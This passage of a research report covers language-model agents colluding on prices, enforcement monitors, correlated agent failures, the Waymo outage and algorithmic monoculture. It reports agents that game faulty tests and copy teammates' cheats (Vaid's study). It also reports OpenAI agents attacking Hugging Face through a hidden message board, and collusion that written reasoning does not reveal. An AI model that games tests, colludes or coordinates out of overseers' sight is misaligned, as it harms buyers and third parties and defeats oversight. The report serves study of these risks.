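| **Four different models instead of four copies** | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits | 40% | 2% |

#### Telling agents not to collude

Telling sellers not to collude has had opposite effects, even on the same model. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the average price of two GPT-5 Mini sellers from 2.31 to 1.04. In *Institutional AI*, a longer written ban raised the average collusion score of pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers from 2.9 to 3.6.

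The markets may explain the difference. In the pricing game, an agent can avoid any appearance of collusion by charging less. In the market with two products, a seller may not classify it as wrong to concentrate on the product it makes more cheaply, although the sellers divide the market if both do so.

An instruction can also push prices lower than an owner would like. At a price of 1.04, each seller in the pricing game would earn only about a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition, so few owners would add such an instruction voluntarily. If a regulator required it, owners could weaken its effect by adding another sentence, since Fish and colleagues showed that even an innocent remark about profitability can raise prices.

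Garra's warning was milder, and the rest of the instructions stayed the same. The warning reduced prices, but in six of the seven runs with the sentence about profitability, prices still ended above the competitive level.

#### Making collusion unprofitable

*Institutional AI* added enforcement by a program that monitored the sellers' output. The program looked for signs such as one seller dominating a product or both sellers changing their output together. It published its rules, told each seller its current status every round, and could respond in stages:

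1. It issued a public warning.
2. It fined the seller 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, depending on its record.
3. It suspended the seller from the market for several rounds.

Sellers could work off penalties by dividing the market less. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, and results improved for every combination of models. But the program had to act often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over 90 runs. Only nine runs needed no enforcement.

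The test also somewhat favoured the remedy, because the program penalised high concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. A seller that learned to stay just below the limits would look competitive even if it had found another way to keep prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, which is encouraging, but part of that fall came from fines, which would not by themselves lower prices for buyers.

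Garra tried a hidden penalty in the market used by Fish and colleagues. A seller's profit for the round was

profit before the penalty − φ × X,

where X was a running total of how far it had overcharged and φ was the estimated chance that a regulator would detect this, which rose with the average price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only that their profits were lower. With the sentence about profitability in their instructions, they stopped close to the competitive price. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5% of their profit on average.

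This result suggests that agents can respond to a law without understanding it, as long as high prices become less profitable. But it comes from seven runs of one model, and the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would not.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found across nine models that agents' written reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion, so a regulator who looks there for evidence of intent could miss it.

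#### Changing who is in the market

Adding a seller had the largest effect in Garra's study. The new seller picked random prices centred on 1.47 rather than trying to undercut anyone, but the language-model sellers still cut their average price from 1.73 to 1.33, below the new competitive price of about 1.38. The third seller in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues had the opposite effect, because it was another patient language model and joined the others at 2.00.

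A new competitor protects buyers best if the existing sellers cannot draw it into a pattern of high prices. This is difficult to arrange outside a simulation, because someone would have to run a real business that set its prices partly at random. An ordinary new entrant might buy the same pricing agent as the existing sellers.

Requiring sellers to use different models would not reliably prevent price fixing. In Lee's market with one of each model, buyers got 94% of what they would gain from competition, but they would have got none of that gain if a regulator had happened to combine Gemini and Claude. The result might also change with the next version of any model. Regulators would need to test the specific combination of models and settings in a market, and repeat the test whenever a major seller updated its agent.

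Restrictions on data have a similar problem. Hiding one seller's prices from the other reduced the rise from 22% to 7% with DeepSeek agents, but only from 57% to 42% with GPT-5-mini. Competitors can usually look up an online shop's prices anyway, and hiding prices from competitors could hide them from customers too.

Online marketplaces have another option because they decide which products customers see first. Keppo and colleagues cite Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, who studied Q-learning sellers and found that a platform can destabilise collusion by steering customers towards cheaper offers. Steering makes undercutting immediately more profitable, and the platform can do it without knowing what the product costs to make. But a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, so it will not always want to do this.

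## Many similar agents making the same mistake

Giving competing sellers different models does not reliably keep prices down, but similarity between agents also creates a danger unrelated to prices. Agents that behave alike can all go wrong at once. Agents with different owners may run on the same model, learn from the same data, rely on the same map or payment service, or copy habits from one another. Each of these is a shared point of failure, meaning that one fault affects all the agents that depend on it.

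### Why correlation matters

Suppose that n agents each fail on a given day with probability p, and that r is the correlation between any two agents' failures. If r is 0, one agent's failure tells us nothing about another's. If r is 1, they always fail together. The variance of the share that fails is

p(1 − p)[1/n + r(1 − 1/n)].

The variance comes from adding p(1 − p) for each of the n agents and r × p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, then dividing the total by n². Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how much the share typically differs from its average.

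If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance (p) of failing on a given day, an average of 10 fail each day whatever the correlation (r). If r is 0, the standard deviation of the share that fails is about 0.3 percentage points, so the number of failures usually stays between 4 and 16. If r is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 4.5 points. At that correlation, adding more agents barely reduces the variance, which cannot fall below r × p(1 − p).

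A correlation of 0.2 could mean that about 450 agents fail on one day in 100 and only five or six fail on each of the other days. An owner who watched the agents for 30 days would have a 74% chance of seeing only good days, and would then estimate the failure rate at about half its true value.

Correlation between agents' failures does not change the average number of failures, so it matters most when harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, traffic can get around one stalled car, but 50 stalled cars can block a neighbourhood.

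### Agents that make the same choice

The Anthropic study that included the fight over a server also found that copies of one model often act alike even when they have many options. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their scores.

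The most wasteful case involved a queue for a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Most of the rejected requests must have been repeats, so the figure is a better measure of wasted effort than of lost work.

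Anthropic suggests that a shared forum, where agents could agree on rules, might prevent such failures. It should help most when agents only need to make different choices. If one agent announces its branch name, for example, the others have a reason to pick different names. The queue problem is harder to solve, because an agent that keeps sending constant requests benefits when the others hold back. Agents could use the forum to agree on a request limit, but the queue's operator would probably have to enforce it.

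Discussion also may not correct an error that agents share. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of the same two kinds of program, although they could communicate, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, less often than by chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

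Bad behaviour can spread through a forum. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The agents set up a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

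### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

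Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' work. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Nothing from other agents** | 7% |
| **Only honest work** | 4% |
| **A cheat marked as accepted** | 94% |
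| **An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision** | 68% |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected** | 34% |
| **An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning** | 82% |
| **An unmarked cheat and a teammate's warning** | 20% |

Agents seem to have treated a reviewer's acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. But agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, which may be why many copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read the code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

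Even in teams whose record was still empty, where agents had no bad example to follow, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. An owner could easily write such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and nothing in the record was marked as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

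Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of this gap could exist because some problems tempted every agent in a network. The smaller experiments, which changed only what agents saw, are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

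Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Such agents could slow the spread of cheating through a mixed group, although Vaid did not test a mixed group. The ranking of models may depend on the task, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's agents belonged to one team, and agents might be warier of code from another company. But companies already build on one another's public code, so a similar record could easily cross between owners.

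### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

Similarity among agents can do harm even when every agent follows the rules and works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant left on its list. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

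In an invented example, two applicants are strong, worth 10 each to either firm, and one is weak, worth nothing. Every ranking orders the two strong applicants at random and may misplace the weak one.

| Where the weak applicant is ranked | Recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Last** | 40% | 45% |
| **Second** | 40% | 55% |
| **First** | 20% | 0% |

The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter. It never ranks the weak applicant first, and it ranks that person last more often. The next table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

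| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 7.25 | 8.90 |
| **This firm uses its recruiter** | 7.00 | 7.40 |

The two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and get 7.25 instead of 7.40. The firm that hires first always gets a strong applicant, but the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, which is the weak applicant 55% of the time. If the second firm had used its own recruiter, a fresh assessment might have caught the mistake.

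The loss here is only 2%, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one with three firms and four applicants, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. If the algorithm were accurate enough, both firms would be better off using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, under fairly broad conditions, firms that choose their own sources of advice will together get at least half the value they would get from the best combination of sources. That limit still allows a loss of nearly half, which would be serious.

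Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that critics have exaggerated the harm of many decision-makers using the same algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Separate algorithms may also make similar errors because they learn from overlapping data, which weakens the case for using several. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate assessment gave the best results. Separate assessments did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse.

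Pooling assessments is a good way to reduce errors of judgement, if firms are willing to pay for all the separate assessments. It does not protect against an outage, because every firm would still depend on the program that combines the assessments.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

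This can happen quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that remote staff can answer 240 requests an hour and normally receive 200. If a power cut raises that to 1,000, then 760 requests will still be waiting after an hour. A car that asks for help at that point will wait more than three hours. A rule that makes each car safer on an ordinary day can therefore leave many cars stuck in the road when many ask for help at once.

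City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. Some cars may have stopped more than once. After a hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency workers waited 53 minutes on one call.

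The cars also got in one another's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving some cars before others, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem. All the cars were in Waymo's fleet, so the company could in principle have decided which should move first. If the cars had belonged to several companies, those companies would have needed a way to agree on the order.

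Waymo responded by giving every car information about power cuts so that it could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. That should help with the next power cut, but other events can affect many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

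### Trading programs that move together

Trading programs that behave alike can destabilize financial markets while earning their owners a profit. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by researchers at the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which Q-learning programs received information about an asset's value and learned how heavily to trade on it. If one program trades heavily, it moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so a cartel would trade more cautiously.

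The programs learned to do this without communicating, but for different reasons in different markets. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned that heavy trading would provoke the others to trade heavily too. When prices were very noisy, each program abandoned heavy trading after a few bad results and never learned that it could be profitable. Goldstein calls the second pattern "artificial stupidity". Because all the programs made the same mistake, it raised their profits, but it also made prices less informative and the asset harder to trade.

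A second study gave the programs the ability to plan ahead. They learned to buy together after good news and push the price above the asset's real value. Investors who buy whatever is rising pushed the price up further, and the programs then sold to them. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each program has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a program that deviates. The programs overcame both problems in simulations where many investors followed price trends.

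Goldstein considers the results credible because a program cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. This argument supports the findings about how programs learn, but not the assumption that real markets resemble the simulated one. Researchers also lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot easily check whether the simulated behavior occurs in practice.

### Common rules and different agents

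Agents still benefit from sharing message formats and rules about who gives way. Two airliners need the same procedure for deciding which one climbs, and drivers need the same convention for making way for an ambulance. Agents have less need to share the software that interprets a situation, the data it relies on or the service they call when they are unsure. TCAS involves both kinds of sharing. Its common procedure gave the two aircraft at Überlingen compatible advice, but both also carried software with the same overly strict conditions for reversing that advice.

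The formula gives a rough estimate of how much using different models reduces the variation. Suppose that the 1,000 agents are split equally among four models instead of all running on one, and that the correlation between agents on the same model is still 0.2. If agents on different models fail independently, the standard deviation falls from 4.5 percentage points to 2.2. If the correlation between agents on different models is 0.1, perhaps because the models learned from similar data, the standard deviation falls only to 3.5.

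Using different models can also increase the total number of failures. If the three additional models each failed 3% of the time instead of 1%, the average would rise from 10 failures a day to 25. That increase would not be worth accepting for agents that book restaurants, whose failures are mostly separate inconveniences. It might be for agents that control vehicles or move large sums of money, if the alternative were an occasional day when hundreds failed together.

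Owners are unlikely to strike this balance by themselves. An owner that switches to the most popular model gets the full benefit if that model is more reliable, but other people suffer much of the harm if the switch makes a simultaneous failure more likely. Regulators or the operators of shared systems may therefore have to limit how much depends on any one model.

Owners could begin by changing the software that checks other agents' work. A checker that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the mistakes it would have made, and Anderson recommends using checkers from a different model family. Changing one checker is much cheaper than replacing half the agents.

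Varying how agents work may also help. Anthropic searched for security flaws with copies of one model, first by assigning each copy its own section of code and then by letting a group coordinate and choose where to look. The first method found 21 flaws and the second found 266, but they had only 12 in common. The results differed partly because the group searched more of the code and ran for longer.

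Identical software is easier to repair because one update can fix every copy, as Waymo's did. But a faulty update can spread just as quickly unless the owner tests it on a few agents first. A flaw in one car's behaviour can also take the whole fleet out of service. In November 2026, California ordered all of Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after problems at construction zones on a single highway, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).
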